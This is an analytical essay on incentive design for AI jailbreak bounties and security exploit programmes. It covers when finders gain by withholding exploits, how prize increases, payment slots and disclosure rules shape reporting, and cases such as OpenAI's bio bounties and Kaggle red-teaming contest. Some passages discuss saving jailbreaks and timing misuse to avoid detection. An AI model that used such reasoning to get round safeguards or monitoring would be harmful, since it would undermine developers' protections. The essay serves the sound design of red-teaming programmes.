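Suppose a finder can report now for a prize V, or wait T months for a later prize V′. Waiting pays off only if the method still works at the end, which has probability t, and nobody else has reported it in the meantime. If rivals rediscover it at a constant rate λ and report it at once, the chance that none of them does so within T months is e^(−λT). The finder may also prefer to have money sooner. A discount rate ρ allows for this by multiplying a payment T months away by e^(−ρT). A finder who cares only about the average payoff should therefore hold the exploit if

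t × V′ × e^(−(λ+ρ)T) > V

Taking logarithms gives the highest rediscovery rate at which waiting still pays:

λ < ln(tV′/V) / T − ρ

If tV′ is less than V, waiting doesn't pay at any rediscovery rate. When the prize is about to double, for example, waiting can pay only if the method has a better than even chance of still working by then. The table shows the monthly chance of rediscovery, 1 − e^(−λ), below which waiting for a doubled prize pays, assuming no discounting.

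| Chance that the method still works | Wait of 1 month | Wait of 3 months | Wait of 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 21% | 11% |
| 70% | 29% | 11% | 5% |
| 60% | 17% | 6% | 3% |
| 50% or less | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |

Discounting matters little over such short periods. At a discount rate of 1% a month, the 21% in the table becomes 20%. Risk aversion could matter more, because reporting brings a guaranteed prize while the payoff from waiting is uncertain.

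RAND estimated a rediscovery rate of just under 6% a year for its private collection of exploits. That is about 0.5% a month, far below most of these limits. Nobody has a comparable estimate for jailbreaks, and their rediscovery rate could be much higher.

### OpenAI's doubled reward

OpenAI has repeated its biology bounties with similar terms. It offered $25,000 for its ChatGPT agent and the same amount as the main reward for GPT-5, with testing from September 16, 2025, according to its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025). The main reward was still $25,000 for GPT-5.5, in a round that opened to applications on April 23, 2026. Eleven weeks later, OpenAI raised the reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and the new GPT-5.6, according to its *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026).

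Someone who found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 near the start, and knew that the reward would double in about three months, could have had a reason to wait. If the method was certain to keep working, waiting would bring a higher reward on average as long as the monthly chance of rediscovery was below about 21%. If the method had a 70% chance of continuing to work, that limit would fall to about 11%. These figures illustrate the rule and are not evidence that anyone waited.

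The method could have had a high chance of still working, because OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 in scope until July 27. For 18 days, a finder could have earned the higher reward with an old method for that model, unless OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards in the meantime. After that, the method would have had to work on GPT-5.6.

The least realistic assumption in the example is that the finder knows about the increase in advance. The main reward had stayed at $25,000 in every earlier round, so there was no reason to expect from its history that it would double. Suppose the finder thought there was a 30% chance of an increase to $50,000 and would otherwise have reported for $25,000 at the end of the three months. The later reward then averages $32,500, and waiting pays only if the monthly chance of rediscovery is below about 8%.

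Now that OpenAI has doubled the reward once, researchers may expect it to do so again and so have a reason to delay reporting. An organiser can remove that reason by promising to pay the higher amount to anyone who reported shortly before an increase. OpenAI did something similar when it later raised its rewards for software flaws, topping up bounties from the previous 30 days. Someone who expected an increase within 30 days and could count on such a top-up would gain nothing by waiting. The July announcement for the biology programme included no such promise.

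The two-tier terms of 2025 gave finders a different reason to save a method. For GPT-5, OpenAI promised $25,000 for the first single prompt to pass all ten questions and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. Once someone wins a first-finder prize, V is zero for everyone else with a method for that prize. A second finder with a different method should therefore save it, since any chance of winning the next round is better than nothing. A finder with two methods should report one and keep the other.

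Whether a saved exploit still qualifies in a later round depends on the rules as well as the model. OpenAI's terms for the ChatGPT agent didn't mention moderation, but its terms for GPT-5 required that the prompt not trigger moderation, which could have disqualified a saved method. For GPT-5.5, the number of questions fell from ten to five, which could have made it easier for an imperfect method to qualify.

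### What rivals do to the value of waiting

More rivals make rediscovery more likely. Suppose each rival has a 2% monthly chance of finding the same method and would report it immediately. With 11 rivals, the combined chance is 20% a month, and waiting three months for a doubled prize is slightly better on average than reporting now. With 12 it is 22%, and the finder should report. With 50 it is 64%, so a finder who waited would very likely lose the prize. But if the weakness stayed open for three months, those 50 rivals would also rediscover it about three times on average, and the organiser would have to triage the duplicates. Finders therefore have less reason to wait when the crowd sends many duplicates.

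This works only if rivals report what they find. In the example with 12 rivals, a finder gets $25,000 by reporting three months before the prize rises to $50,000. Waiting is worth about $24,200 on average if every rival would report at once, about $29,200 if half of them would also wait, and about $35,700 if all of them would. These figures assume that the organiser picks a winner at random if several people submit the same method on the day the prize rises. Expecting others to wait makes waiting more attractive, even though they will all compete on the same day.

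A predictable prize increase is especially risky because it encourages finders to withhold exploits. People who find the method in the last month before the increase have the most to gain from holding it, since the wait is short. Because they don't report it, waiting is also safer for those who found it earlier. An organiser that plans to raise its prize should avoid announcing the date in advance, or make the increase retroactive.

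The payment rule also determines which rivals matter. Under OpenAI's terms for GPT-5.5, anyone who found any universal jailbreak could take the prize, even with a different method. If there is a 5% monthly chance that someone rediscovers the same method and a 20% chance that someone finds another, the chance of losing the prize is 24% and the finder should report. Anthropic pays for each novel universal jailbreak, so only the 5% counts there and the finder would gain by waiting for a doubled reward. Compared with paying for every new method, a winner-take-all prize thus discourages withholding until someone wins and encourages it afterwards.

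### Holding a partial find to build a full one

Breidenbach and colleagues analysed a finder who has part of an exploit and wants the rest. They designed a system called Hydra for smart contracts, which often hold large sums of money. Several programmers independently write versions of the same contract, and Hydra runs every version on each input. The contract proceeds only if the versions agree. A disagreement means at least one version is wrong, so the contract stops and automatically pays a bounty to whoever supplied the input.

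A bug in only one version can't be exploited, because the versions would disagree and that would stop the attempt. To steal the money, an attacker needs an input that makes every version fail in the same way. Someone who has found a bug in one version can claim the bounty immediately or keep searching for a full exploit, at the risk that somebody else will trigger the bounty first.

Let h be the rate at which honest researchers find partial bugs and m the rate at which the attacker does. Let g, the exploit gap, be the number of partial bugs for every full exploit. If three versions each fail on 10% of candidate attacks, independently of one another, at least one fails on 27.1% and all three fail on 0.1%, so g is 271. The attacker finds full exploits at rate m/g, and the chance of finding one before an honest researcher claims the bounty is

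(m/g) / (h + m/g) = 1 / (1 + gh/m)

Reporting the partial bug is therefore the better choice if

bounty > balance / (1 + gh/m)

where the balance is the money an attacker could steal. With $1 million in the contract, equal search rates and a gap of 271, a bounty of about $3,700 is enough. Programs do tend to share faults, so the assumption of independence is too generous. But when Breidenbach and colleagues reanalysed a NASA experiment in which programmers had written versions of the same software, they estimated an average gap of 4,400 for groups of three. With that gap, a bounty of about $230 would protect the $1 million.

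Such a small bounty works only before the attacker has a full exploit. Someone who already has one would report it only for more than the contract holds, and the system can't detect the bug because all the versions give the same output. The calculation also assumes that other people are searching. If honest researchers worked at a hundredth of the attacker's rate, the bounty would have to be about $22,000, even with a gap of 4,400.

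On a public blockchain, a finder may be able to remove the risk of waiting. Claims are visible before the network processes them, so an attacker with the same bug can watch for a rival's claim and pay a higher fee to have their own processed first, which is called front-running. In the $1 million example with a gap of 4,400, a $1,000 bounty would normally be more than enough to make reporting worthwhile. But an attacker who can front-run keeps that $1,000 as a fallback while searching for the full exploit, so withholding is worth about $1,227. For this attacker, withholding beats reporting unless the bounty exceeds $1 million.

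Breidenbach and colleagues proposed to solve this by hiding the claims. A finder sends a deposit to a random-looking address, so the claim resembles an ordinary payment, and later reveals what it was for. Attackers can't see when a rival has made a claim, so to be sure of being ahead they would have to keep making hidden claims of their own, which the deposits make expensive. For a $100,000 bounty over one week, with about 25 minutes allowed to reveal each claim, a deposit of $278 is enough to make this strategy unprofitable.

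Private jailbreak programmes already hide submissions from rivals, so front-running is less of a concern there. Finders still have to choose whether to report a partial method or keep it secret while they try to extend it. When Anthropic cut its reward for a partial success from $21,875 to $5,000, with $35,000 on offer for a universal jailbreak, it also gave them a stronger reason to keep it secret. Suppose Anthropic would block a partial method once it was reported, and a finder who held one and failed to extend it would get nothing. Under the old terms, holding had the higher expected reward if the chance of completing the method was above about 63%. Under the new terms, that threshold is about 14%.

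That comparison exaggerates the problem if a finder who fails to extend the method can still report it at the end of the round. An organiser could make early reporting safer by promising not to change the test system until the round ends. Finders could then collect a partial reward and keep working, but the organiser would have to leave the weakness unfixed for longer.

### Waiting for the right moment to attack

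A finder who means to use an exploit also has to decide when. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models an attacker, such as a government, whose potential gain from an attack varies over time. Using the exploit may expose it, so an attacker who uses it for something minor could lose it before something important comes along. But somebody may fix the flaw while the attacker waits.

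They describe an exploit by two probabilities. Persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work in the next period if the attacker doesn't use it now. It combines the risks that the waiting rule separates into t and λ. Stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work if the attacker does use it. The attacker sets a threshold and attacks whenever the stakes are at least that high. If u is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold, g is now the average gain when they do, and w is the value today of a dollar in the next period, the exploit is worth

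u × g / (1 − wP + u × w × (P − S))

In their main example, the stakes each year are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, w is 0.9, and using the exploit halves its chance of survival. If an unused exploit is certain to survive, the attacker should wait for stakes of at least 4, and the exploit is worth 7.69. If its chance of surviving unused is 80%, the attacker should wait for stakes of at least 3, and it is worth 5.77. If that chance is 10%, the attacker should use it immediately whatever the stakes, and it is worth 3.66.

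More searching by others lowers an exploit's persistence. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that attackers will then use their exploits sooner, and that exploits will sell for less. The effect on safety is mixed, because attackers have less valuable exploits and less time to use them, but some attacks may come sooner. The lower price also gives a bounty a better chance of competing with a buyer.

Stealth has the opposite effect. With persistence at 80%, an attacker should wait for stakes of at least 3 if stealth is 10%, but should attack at any stakes if stealth is also 80%, because using the exploit is then no more likely to lose it than holding it. Someone who uses a jailbreak on a hosted AI model has to send it through the developer's servers. Better monitoring there would reduce stealth and so deter minor misuse, but a patient attacker might save the jailbreak for something more serious.

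The best threshold also rises when a few occasions matter far more than the rest. If the six possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and the exploit is certain to survive unused, the attacker should wait for one of the top two outcomes instead of the top three. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what they see when little is at stake. A long period without known misuse could mean that no jailbreak exists, but it could also mean that someone is holding one back until the stakes are higher.

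Axelrod and Iliev tested their model against four historical cases, including Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. Stuxnet relied on four previously unknown flaws, and fixing any one might have disabled it. If each flaw had an independent 90% chance of surviving a year, all four would survive only 66% of the time, so the attackers had good reason to act soon. The cases are weak tests because outsiders have to guess the stakes and probabilities after seeing what happened. Axelrod and Iliev judged that one case, a Chinese restriction on mineral exports, didn't fit the model because China had acted too early, but a different estimate of the stakes could have made the case fit.

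### Paying would-be attackers to report

Some would-be attackers will report an exploit if the bounty is large enough. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* models a Tullock contest in which an organiser and many hackers search for the same flaw, and each hacker would gain a different amount from misusing it. Some would gain so little from misuse that they search only if there is a bounty. Others would attack if there were no bounty but prefer to report once the bounty exceeds what they would gain from misuse. The rest would gain so much from misuse that the organiser can't profitably outbid them.

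Winning over potential attackers can benefit the organiser even if they search no better than its own staff, because it prevents the damage they would have done. This may explain why a company with a strong internal team would still run a bounty. The model also predicts that the organiser will search less itself once it offers one. The attackers it can't win over may then work harder because they face less competition from the organiser, although they face more from other hackers. Overall, a successful attack still becomes less likely.

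The organiser has to pay everyone the same bounty, including finders who would report a flaw for less. Suppose a successful attack would cost the organiser $200,000, and some hackers could gain $40,000 from misusing the flaw. Everyone else would report it for $5,000. Raising the bounty from $5,000 to $40,000 saves the organiser $160,000 whenever a would-be attacker finds the flaw first, but costs an extra $35,000 whenever somebody else does. If the higher bounty doesn't change who finds flaws, the increase is worthwhile only if would-be attackers account for more than about 18% of first finds.

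If cheap AI tools bring in many hobbyists, would-be attackers become a smaller share of the people who find an exploit first. A high bounty could then be less worthwhile for the organiser, who may stop outbidding the attackers' other options. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* finds cases in which the best bounty falls as the number of cooperative researchers rises. The newcomers' searches still make the system safer, but the lower bounty offsets some of the benefit.

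Paying more for reports that take more work reduces the reward for people who want an easy bounty and gives those who already have a working exploit more reason to hand it over. Apple, for example, has capped the reward at half the maximum for reports without a working exploit. For jailbreaks, offering a full reward for getting the model to answer every question and a small one for partial success has a similar effect, though it also encourages people to hold back partial finds.

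The *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* model also predicts that organisers will set bounties lower than is best for society, since they ignore some of the benefits to other people. Prices on the grey market, where brokers buy exploits without telling the developer, suggest how large the gap can be. Breidenbach and colleagues reported that Apple's top bounty was $200,000 when one broker offered $1.5 million for certain iPhone exploits. Those software prices from 2018 may be a poor guide to jailbreaks, which a developer might block for every user at once by updating its servers.

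A higher bounty won't persuade everyone to report an exploit. A government that wants one for a specific operation may pay more than any company would, and someone who intends to cause mass harm may not care about money. In those cases, the organiser has to rely on someone else finding and reporting the weakness first.

### Payment slots and contest dates

Administrative rules can also make withholding profitable. Google (2023) introduced kernelCTF to concentrate its rewards on the latest stable Linux kernel and its own experimental defences. To win, researchers have to break into a test machine and retrieve a piece of text as proof. In one version of the rules, from when the main target ran Linux 6.1, an exploit earned a base reward of $21,337, and bonuses could add $50,000. Google paid only for the first successful submission against each kernel version on that target, and released a new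 version every two to four weeks.

Suppose four researchers have working exploits for different flaws when a new version arrives. One gets the reward, and the others wait for later versions. If nobody else joins, the last of the four waits through three more releases, or six to twelve weeks. Researchers who report their flaws to the kernel's maintainers during that time could lose the reward, because the next version might include the fix. The rule gives them a reason to keep serious flaws secret even though they would rather report them and be paid.

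Google may have limited the payments because it wanted to control its costs, or because it mainly wanted to learn how exploits got past its defences. Either aim could justify the rule, but an organiser could also control costs by accepting every valid exploit immediately and paying the finders in turn, with each reward fixed on the day of the report.

Other kernelCTF rules encourage prompt reporting. A researcher who has exploited an unpatched flaw first sends Google a hash of the exploit, then has to report the flaw to the kernel's maintainers within seven days. The hash protects the researcher from losing the reward to someone who copies the idea once a fix appears. Without the deadline, researchers could register a find, keep it secret for as long as they liked and still be sure of being first.

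Researchers who rely on a public patch have a reason to hurry instead. They use flaws that the maintainers have fixed but that are still present on Google's test machine, so they need to finish before the next update. In *Patch-Gapping the Google Container-Optimized OS for $0*, h0mbre describes working on one such flaw when Google announced a new release. The flaw survived that release, and one of the payment slots was still open. But h0mbre couldn't tell from the public spreadsheet at the time that somebody else had already used the flaw against another target, and the work earned nothing.

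A contest on a fixed date can have the same effect as a payment slot. STAR Labs' *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days* (2026) gives an entrant's account of TyphoonPwn, a competition with cash prizes of 70,000, 35,000 and 17,500 for the first three people to take control of a Linux machine. The organisers randomly chose the order in which to test the exploits. The day before the contest, the 11 participants learned their places in the queue and could either submit their exploits or withdraw.

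The entrant drew eighth place, so at least five of the seven people ahead had to fail for the exploit to be tested. The chance of that would be 23% if each had an independent 50% chance of success, and less than 1% if each had an 80% chance. The entrant submitted anyway, but three others won first and nobody tested the exploit. A few days later, the entrant learned that someone else had reported the same flaw two days before the contest.

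The account gives no date for the discovery, so it isn't clear whether the entrant could have reported the flaw much earlier. The flaw had been in Linux for two or three years, and the entrant found it with the help of AI. Each new AI model could suddenly make an old flaw easy for many people to find, so a constant rediscovery rate would be a poor guide to the risk of waiting.

Some organisers set a minimum reward to discourage waiting. Immunefi (2026) lists a bounty from Hermetica, a cryptocurrency project, that pays 10% of the funds a critical flaw puts at risk, up to $100,000. If a new contract held only $50,000, someone who found a flaw in it would earn $5,000 and might wait for customers to deposit more. Hermetica guarantees at least $20,000, which it says is meant to discourage researchers from withholding reports. This removes the incentive to wait while the funds at risk are below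 $200,000. Between $200,000 and $1 million, the reward grows with deposits, so a finder who expects deposits to double within three months faces the same choice as someone who expects a prize to double.

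## Publishing what was found

Whether a finder reports a method or withholds it depends partly on what the organiser will do with the report. The organiser can announce that somebody has succeeded without saying how, show the method to rivals who are still competing, or publish it openly, where attackers can read it too.

Different forms of disclosure have different effects. Rivals who learn only that a jailbreak exists still have to find one, while those who see the method can copy it. Publishing the method to the world also reaches people who never entered the contest, so the organiser has to consider misuse as well as incentives. An argument for keeping successes secret during a contest therefore has no bearing on whether to publish the methods a month after it ends.

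### Announcing that somebody has succeeded

If nobody knows whether a safeguard can be broken, and the organiser promises to announce any success at once, researchers can infer from each day without an announcement that their rivals have failed too. They become more doubtful that a jailbreak exists, and some give up. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2017), in *Contests for Experimentation*, found that an organiser can sometimes do better by keeping successes secret until the end and sharing the prize equally among everyone who succeeded.

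Their two-round example shows why, with amounts converted here to dollars. Two researchers compete for $20,000. There is a 50% chance that a jailbreak exists. Each attempt costs $2,000 and finds an existing jailbreak half the time. The organiser wants only one find. If it announces successes and pays only the first finder, both researchers try in the first round. If both fail, the chance that a jailbreak exists drops to 20%, so each researcher's second attempt has a 10% chance of success. A success would earn $15,000 on average, because the rival might succeed in the same round and take half. The expected payment from a second attempt is therefore $1,500, which is less than the $2,000 cost, so both researchers stop.

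Now suppose the organiser hides the results of the first round and shares the prize. A researcher who has failed doesn't know whether the rival succeeded. There is a one-in-six chance that the rival did, in which case a jailbreak certainly exists and another attempt has an even chance of earning $10,000. If the rival also failed, another attempt is worth $1,500, as before. On average, another attempt is worth about $2,083, so the researcher tries again.

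| Rule | Value of a second attempt after failing | Does the researcher try again? |
|---|---|---|
| Announce successes, pay the first finder | $1,500 if the rival failed too | No |
| Announce successes, share the prize | $1,500 if the rival failed too; $5,000 if the rival succeeded | Only if the rival succeeded |
| Hide successes, pay the first finder | $1,250 | No |
| Hide successes, share the prize | $2,083 | Yes |

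Hiding successes and sharing the prize together raise coverage from 75% to 94%, and raise the expected number of duplicates, if a jailbreak exists, from 0.25 to 0.56. Neither change helps by itself. Hiding successes without sharing the prize gives a researcher even less reason to continue, because they might already have lost all of it. Sharing the prize while successes are public encourages a second attempt only after the rival has succeeded, when the organiser no longer needs one.

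### When to keep a success secret

In the general model, Halac and colleagues let any number of researchers search for as long as they like. Let a be the chance that an hour of search finds a jailbreak that exists, and let c now be the cost of that hour. A researcher who knew that a jailbreak existed, but would have to share the prize with one other finder, would expect about aV/2 from another hour. The best rule depends on how this kind of reward compares with the cost:

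- If aV/2 is less than c, the organiser should announce the first success at once and pay only that finder.
- If aV/n is more than c, it should reveal nothing until the end and share the prize equally.
- In between, it should share the prize equally and announce only when m people have succeeded, where m is the largest number for which aV/m is at least c.

Contests with these rules are the most likely to produce a discovery, among those that pay out the whole prize if anyone succeeds and never pay a later finder more than an earlier one. This result comes from a model in which researchers are equally able.

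Suppose the prize is $25,000 and an hour costs $50. If an hour has a 1% chance of success, aV is $250, and another hour is worth working if at most five people share the prize. With up to five researchers, the organiser should keep every success secret. With 20, it should make an announcement when the fifth person succeeds. If an hour has only a 0.3% chance of success, aV is $75, and the hour is not worth working if the prize is shared with even one other person. The organiser should then announce the first success and pay only that finder.

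Hiding successes and sharing the prize can raise coverage enough to be worthwhile. With two researchers, a 1% hourly chance of success and a 50% chance that a jailbreak exists, the formulas imply that each researcher gives up after 69 hours under an announced winner-take-all rule, which gives coverage of 75%. Hiding successes and sharing the prize keeps them searching for up to 92 hours and raises coverage to 84%, or to 88% with four researchers. Under the announced rule, coverage stays at 75% however many people take part, because they all stop when the chance that a jailbreak exists has fallen to 20%, and a larger group reaches that point sooner.

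The result depends on researchers learning from each other's failures, which is why it differs from the earlier finding that a single prize attracts the most searchers. The announced winner-take-all rule is best if everyone already believes that a jailbreak exists, because they then learn nothing when no winner is announced. It is also best if researchers' methods differ so much that one person's failure is little evidence about another's chances. Many researchers probably assume that any model can be broken somehow, but doubt seems more realistic for a universal jailbreak of a strong safeguard. Even there, the lack of a winner may not discourage everyone, since all four finishers in Anthropic's public challenge succeeded after five days without one.

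Keeping a success secret may be difficult. In the model, when aV/n is more than c, a finder has no reason to tell rivals, because the news would make them search harder and reduce the finder's share. A real finder may still want to boast. Rivals might also learn of the find if they notice that the organiser has fixed the weakness, but leaving it open until the deadline exposes users for longer. Equal sharing also rewards anyone who reports the same find through several accounts.

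*Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation* (Deck and Kimbrough, 2017) reports a laboratory test of the two-round version with 56 people. Participants decided whether to draw poker chips from a bag that had an 80% chance of containing some green ones. A green chip could win $40, and each draw they declined earned them $6. When each draw from a good bag had a 75% chance of success, hiding results and sharing the prize was the better design in theory. Participants who had failed once were 60 percentage points more likely to draw again under that design than under winner-take-all with announced results when their rival had also failed.

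When the chance was 25%, the theory favoured the announced rule, but people tried again about equally often under both rules. Hiding results also led to more second attempts in winner-take-all contests at the 75% setting, where the theory predicted that people would stop. They may have given too little thought to whether a rival had already won. An organiser might therefore gain from secrecy more often than the model predicts. But all participants faced the four rules in the same order, and deciding whether to draw a second chip is only a rough proxy for deciding whether to commit weeks of work.

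### Showing rivals the method

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, ran a field experiment in which some competitors could copy each other's work. They recruited 733 members of TopCoder, a platform for programming contests, and gave them two weeks to write a program that analysed genetic sequences for Harvard Medical School. They divided the members at random into three groups of similar ability. The first group could see rivals' scores but not their code. The second could read every submission immediately. The third gained the same access after one week.

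Each group had $1,000 in prizes a week. The five highest scorers got all the money in groups where the code stayed hidden. Where it was open, they got half, and the other half went to the people whose earlier code they said they had used. Naming those people didn't reduce a high scorer's prize, so high scorers had no financial reason to deny them credit.

| | Code hidden until the end | Code open in the second week | Code open throughout |
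|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 245 | 244 | 244 |
| People who submitted | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score (out of 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Open code reduced effort. Fewer people took part, and those who answered a survey reported working an average of 10 hours, compared with 14 in the group with hidden code. If the respondents were typical, the open group worked about half as many hours in total. Yet the open group produced by far the best program, because people improved on each other's work. Of the 33 people who submitted something, 30 had read other people's code.

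The open group also tried fewer approaches. This could partly reflect its smaller number of submissions, but two submissions picked at random were also more likely to use the same approach, at about 15% compared with 10% when the code was hidden.

Each rule was tested on only one group, so chance could have affected the results, especially the best score, which depends on a single person. The rules also differed in prizes as well as disclosure, with the open group's prizes for high scores half as large. Contest theory predicts that people put in less effort for a smaller prize, although payments for reused code made up some of the difference.

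A programming contest needs one excellent program, and entrants can write a better one by building on earlier entries. An organiser that wants to know the most an attacker could do with a model has a similar aim, and might benefit from letting researchers combine partial methods. Sharing methods is riskier for an organiser that wants to find as many separate weaknesses as possible, because researchers may refine a method they have seen instead of looking for other weaknesses. Sharing would also make the number of people who broke the model a poor guide to how easy it was to break.

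Showing code only in the second week is a possible compromise. The group that worked this way made more than twice as many submissions as the fully open group and tried nearly as many approaches as the closed one, while its best score fell between theirs. A jailbreak contest could begin with private searches and then let participants build on what others had found. But participants who expected the second stage would have a reason to save a strong method for it unless the first stage paid well enough.

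### Publishing between rounds

Suppose an organiser runs two rounds and publishes the winning methods in between. A finder has a method that would win V₁ in the first round. If they report it, all n competitors in the second round, including the finder, will know it, and one of them at random will win V₂. Reporting is therefore worth

V₁ + V₂/n

If the finder waits, the method may lose its value before the second round, because a rival reports it or the organiser happens to block it. Let d be the probability of this. Waiting is worth (1 − d)V₂, so it pays if

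V₂(1 − d − 1/n) > V₁

With ten competitors and a 20% chance of losing the method's value, V₂ must be more than 1.43 times V₁. If the first prize is $20,000, the second must exceed about $28,600. With equal prizes, reporting first is always better.

If the rules let a method win twice, and the organiser neither publishes the method nor fixes the weakness between rounds, reporting in the first round always pays. The finder collects V₁ and still has the same chance of winning V₂. If the organiser fixes the weakness after the first round, a finder who reports can't use the method again, so waiting pays if (1 − d)V₂ is more than V₁.

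| What happens after a report | Second prize needed if d is 20% | Second prize needed if d is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Publication, 2 competitors | 3.33 × V₁ | Waiting never pays |
| Publication, 5 competitors | 1.67 × V₁ | 3.33 × V₁ |
| Publication, 10 competitors | 1.43 × V₁ | 2.50 × V₁ |
| Publication, 50 competitors | 1.28 × V₁ | 2.08 × V₁ |
| A fix | 1.25 × V₁ | 2.00 × V₁ |

A larger crowd has two effects on the decision to wait. It lowers the finder's chance of winning the second prize after publication, which makes waiting more attractive in the table, but it also makes rediscovery more likely. If each rival has a 2.5% chance of finding and reporting the method between rounds, waiting is worthwhile only if the second prize is at least 2.1 times the first with two competitors, 1.4 times with seven and 3.7 times with 50. Publication between rounds gives finders the most reason to wait in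 a fairly small contest, where enough rivals could copy the method but few are likely to find it themselves.

An organiser can avoid the problem by publishing only after the last round. A delay like Gray Swan's 30 days protects a finder from being copied during that contest, but not in a later one that accepts the same method. An organiser could also pay finders when rivals reuse their work, as Boudreau and Lakhani did. If the original finder in the example with ten competitors got half of V₂ whenever somebody else won with the published method, V₂ would have to be more than four times V₁ for waiting to be more profitable. This works only if the organiser can recognise the method in another person's entry, and competitors have good reason to disguise it because crediting the finder would lose them half the prize.

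### A contest that required publication

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released two language models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Anyone could download their weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Infosecurity Magazine reported that OpenAI opened a contest the same day on Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, with a $500,000 prize fund for finding flaws in the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b.

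Teams of up to five people had three weeks to submit up to five findings. They had to explain their methods in a public write-up and support each finding with reproducible experiments. A panel from OpenAI and other laboratories chose the winners, and ten teams were to receive $50,000 each, according to Turkmenportal. Teams gained nothing by reporting early, because they all had the same deadline and there was no prize for being first. They also had no later round to save a method for.

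More than 5,900 people took part in OpenAI's red-teaming challenge and over 600 entries were ranked, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). Teams had at most five people, so 600 entries could have come from no more than 3,000 people, and roughly half of the participants or more probably never submitted anything. If the teams were equally good, each had about a 1.7% chance of being one of the ten winners and an expected prize of about $830. At $50 an hour, that would pay for less than 17 hours of work in total across the team. Publication offered another reward. The security company Holistic AI, one of the winners, used its result to promote its product, and the research centre MCML publicised its team's place in the top 20.

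Public write-ups also let outsiders check the work. One entrant, ndurner, later corrected a chart in his own write-up, where a mistake in the baseline had made an effect appear to go in the opposite direction. He also released the prompts, code and other materials needed to repeat the experiments. Even a careful entry like his can contain a serious error. The judges could easily have missed such errors, because they had up to 3,000 findings to assess in a planned 16 days, or nearly 190 a day.

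Publication also makes it easier to judge whether a find is new. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety' Practices*, noted that the contest rewarded "novel" vulnerabilities. When the entries are public, anyone can compare them with each other and with earlier research, whereas researchers in a private programme usually can't see each other's reports.

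OpenAI also said it would publish a report and a set of test questions based on the confirmed findings. Other developers could run such tests on their own models, and researchers could study the causes of a weakness instead of rediscovering it. This reuse benefits people who paid nothing towards the prizes, so an organiser that considers only its own interests will undervalue it.

### Waiting for a fix

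Publishing a jailbreak can help attackers who could never have found it themselves. How much harm this does before a fix depends on what attackers already know. Suppose early publication would add $5,000 a day in harm from misuse and give defenders and researchers $1,000 a day in benefits. If the developer needs 30 days to fix the weakness, publishing immediately causes a net loss to society of $120,000. If attackers already know the method, publication might add only $500 a day in harm, and delay would do more harm than good.

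Fast rediscovery therefore weakens the case for secrecy. RAND estimated a low rediscovery rate for its private collection of exploits, which would support delaying publication by weeks or months. The claim that maintainers should treat any flaw found with a language model as already public supports a much shorter delay. Neither the estimate nor the claim is about jailbreaks, and the right delay could differ between a simple prompt that many people might try and an elaborate method that took weeks to develop.

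A developer can change a hosted model's safeguards for every user at once and then publish the findings. With an open model such as gpt-oss-20b, it can release a better version but can't change the copies people have already downloaded, so waiting for a complete fix would mean never publishing. Attackers can also study their own copies where the developer can't monitor them for misuse, and companies that run the model need to know about its weaknesses so that they can add their own safeguards. The case for publication is therefore stronger than with a hosted model, but a dangerous method would also keep working on old copies for years.

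A developer that controls the publication date may feel little pressure to finish a fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, therefore normally gives the responsible company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. A deadline works well when the company can fix the flaw by working harder. But if a jailbreak has no known fix, the only effect of such a deadline might be that attackers know when to expect the method.

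RedTeam Arena's organisers set a publication delay without such a negotiation. LMSYS, the group behind the Chatbot Arena model rankings, launched the game in 2024 with a community of jailbreakers. Players competed on a leaderboard by trying to make models say forbidden words, and the organisers planned to release the data after a short delay to allow for responsible disclosure. A short delay was probably enough because a mildly rude word does little harm, but it would be much harder to defend for detailed answers about biological weapons.

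### Confidentiality, and researchers who refuse it

Unlike its Kaggle contest, OpenAI's biology bounties keep findings confidential under a non-disclosure agreement, which also covers participants' prompts, the model's answers and communications with OpenAI. Confidentiality makes sense if a published method could help somebody cause mass harm or be adapted to another developer's model. But it also prevents outsiders from checking how hard people searched, whether the test was fair and whether a fix worked.

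Confidentiality reduces the reward for researchers who want to publish. In the free-entry example, an organiser that forbids publication has to offer a $25,000 prize to attract 22 searchers. If being able to publish is worth $10,000 to the first finder, an organiser that allows it could attract the same number with a $15,000 prize. Someone who cares more about publication than money may not take part for any realistic prize if publication is forbidden.

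Such people can refuse the terms and still report the flaw. In 2019, the security researcher Jonathan Leitschuh told the video-call company Zoom about a flaw that could let a website turn on a Mac user's camera. He declined a bounty because its terms would have stopped him from publishing even after a fix, and published his findings after giving the company 90 days. Zoom got the report for free but lost control over when the public learned of the flaw.

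Developers of AI models don't publish figures on how many people turn down their programmes because of confidentiality. The number of people who stayed inactive in Anthropic's invited programme isn't a reliable substitute, since they may have been too busy or have expected to fail. An organiser could learn more by asking people who decline why they did so. Those who decline because of confidentiality may be unusually valuable, because someone with a public record of finding jailbreaks has proven skill and a strong interest in publishing more.

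A narrower confidentiality agreement would lose fewer researchers. The organiser could keep dangerous answers and working prompts secret permanently, but let researchers announce that they had succeeded and describe the general weakness once it was fixed. It could also set a date on which the restrictions end unless an independent reviewer extends them. Anthropic's current terms let participants publish only with its consent, so the company whose safeguard failed decides whether they can publish.

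### Reports that concern several developers

A private agreement between one finder and one developer works badly when the same method breaks other companies' models. CAISI found that attacks often transfer between models, which suggests that this problem is common, at least for attacks on agents. If the developer fixes the weakness and publishes it, users of rival models may still be exposed, but if it says nothing, its rivals may not learn of the weakness until an attacker uses it.

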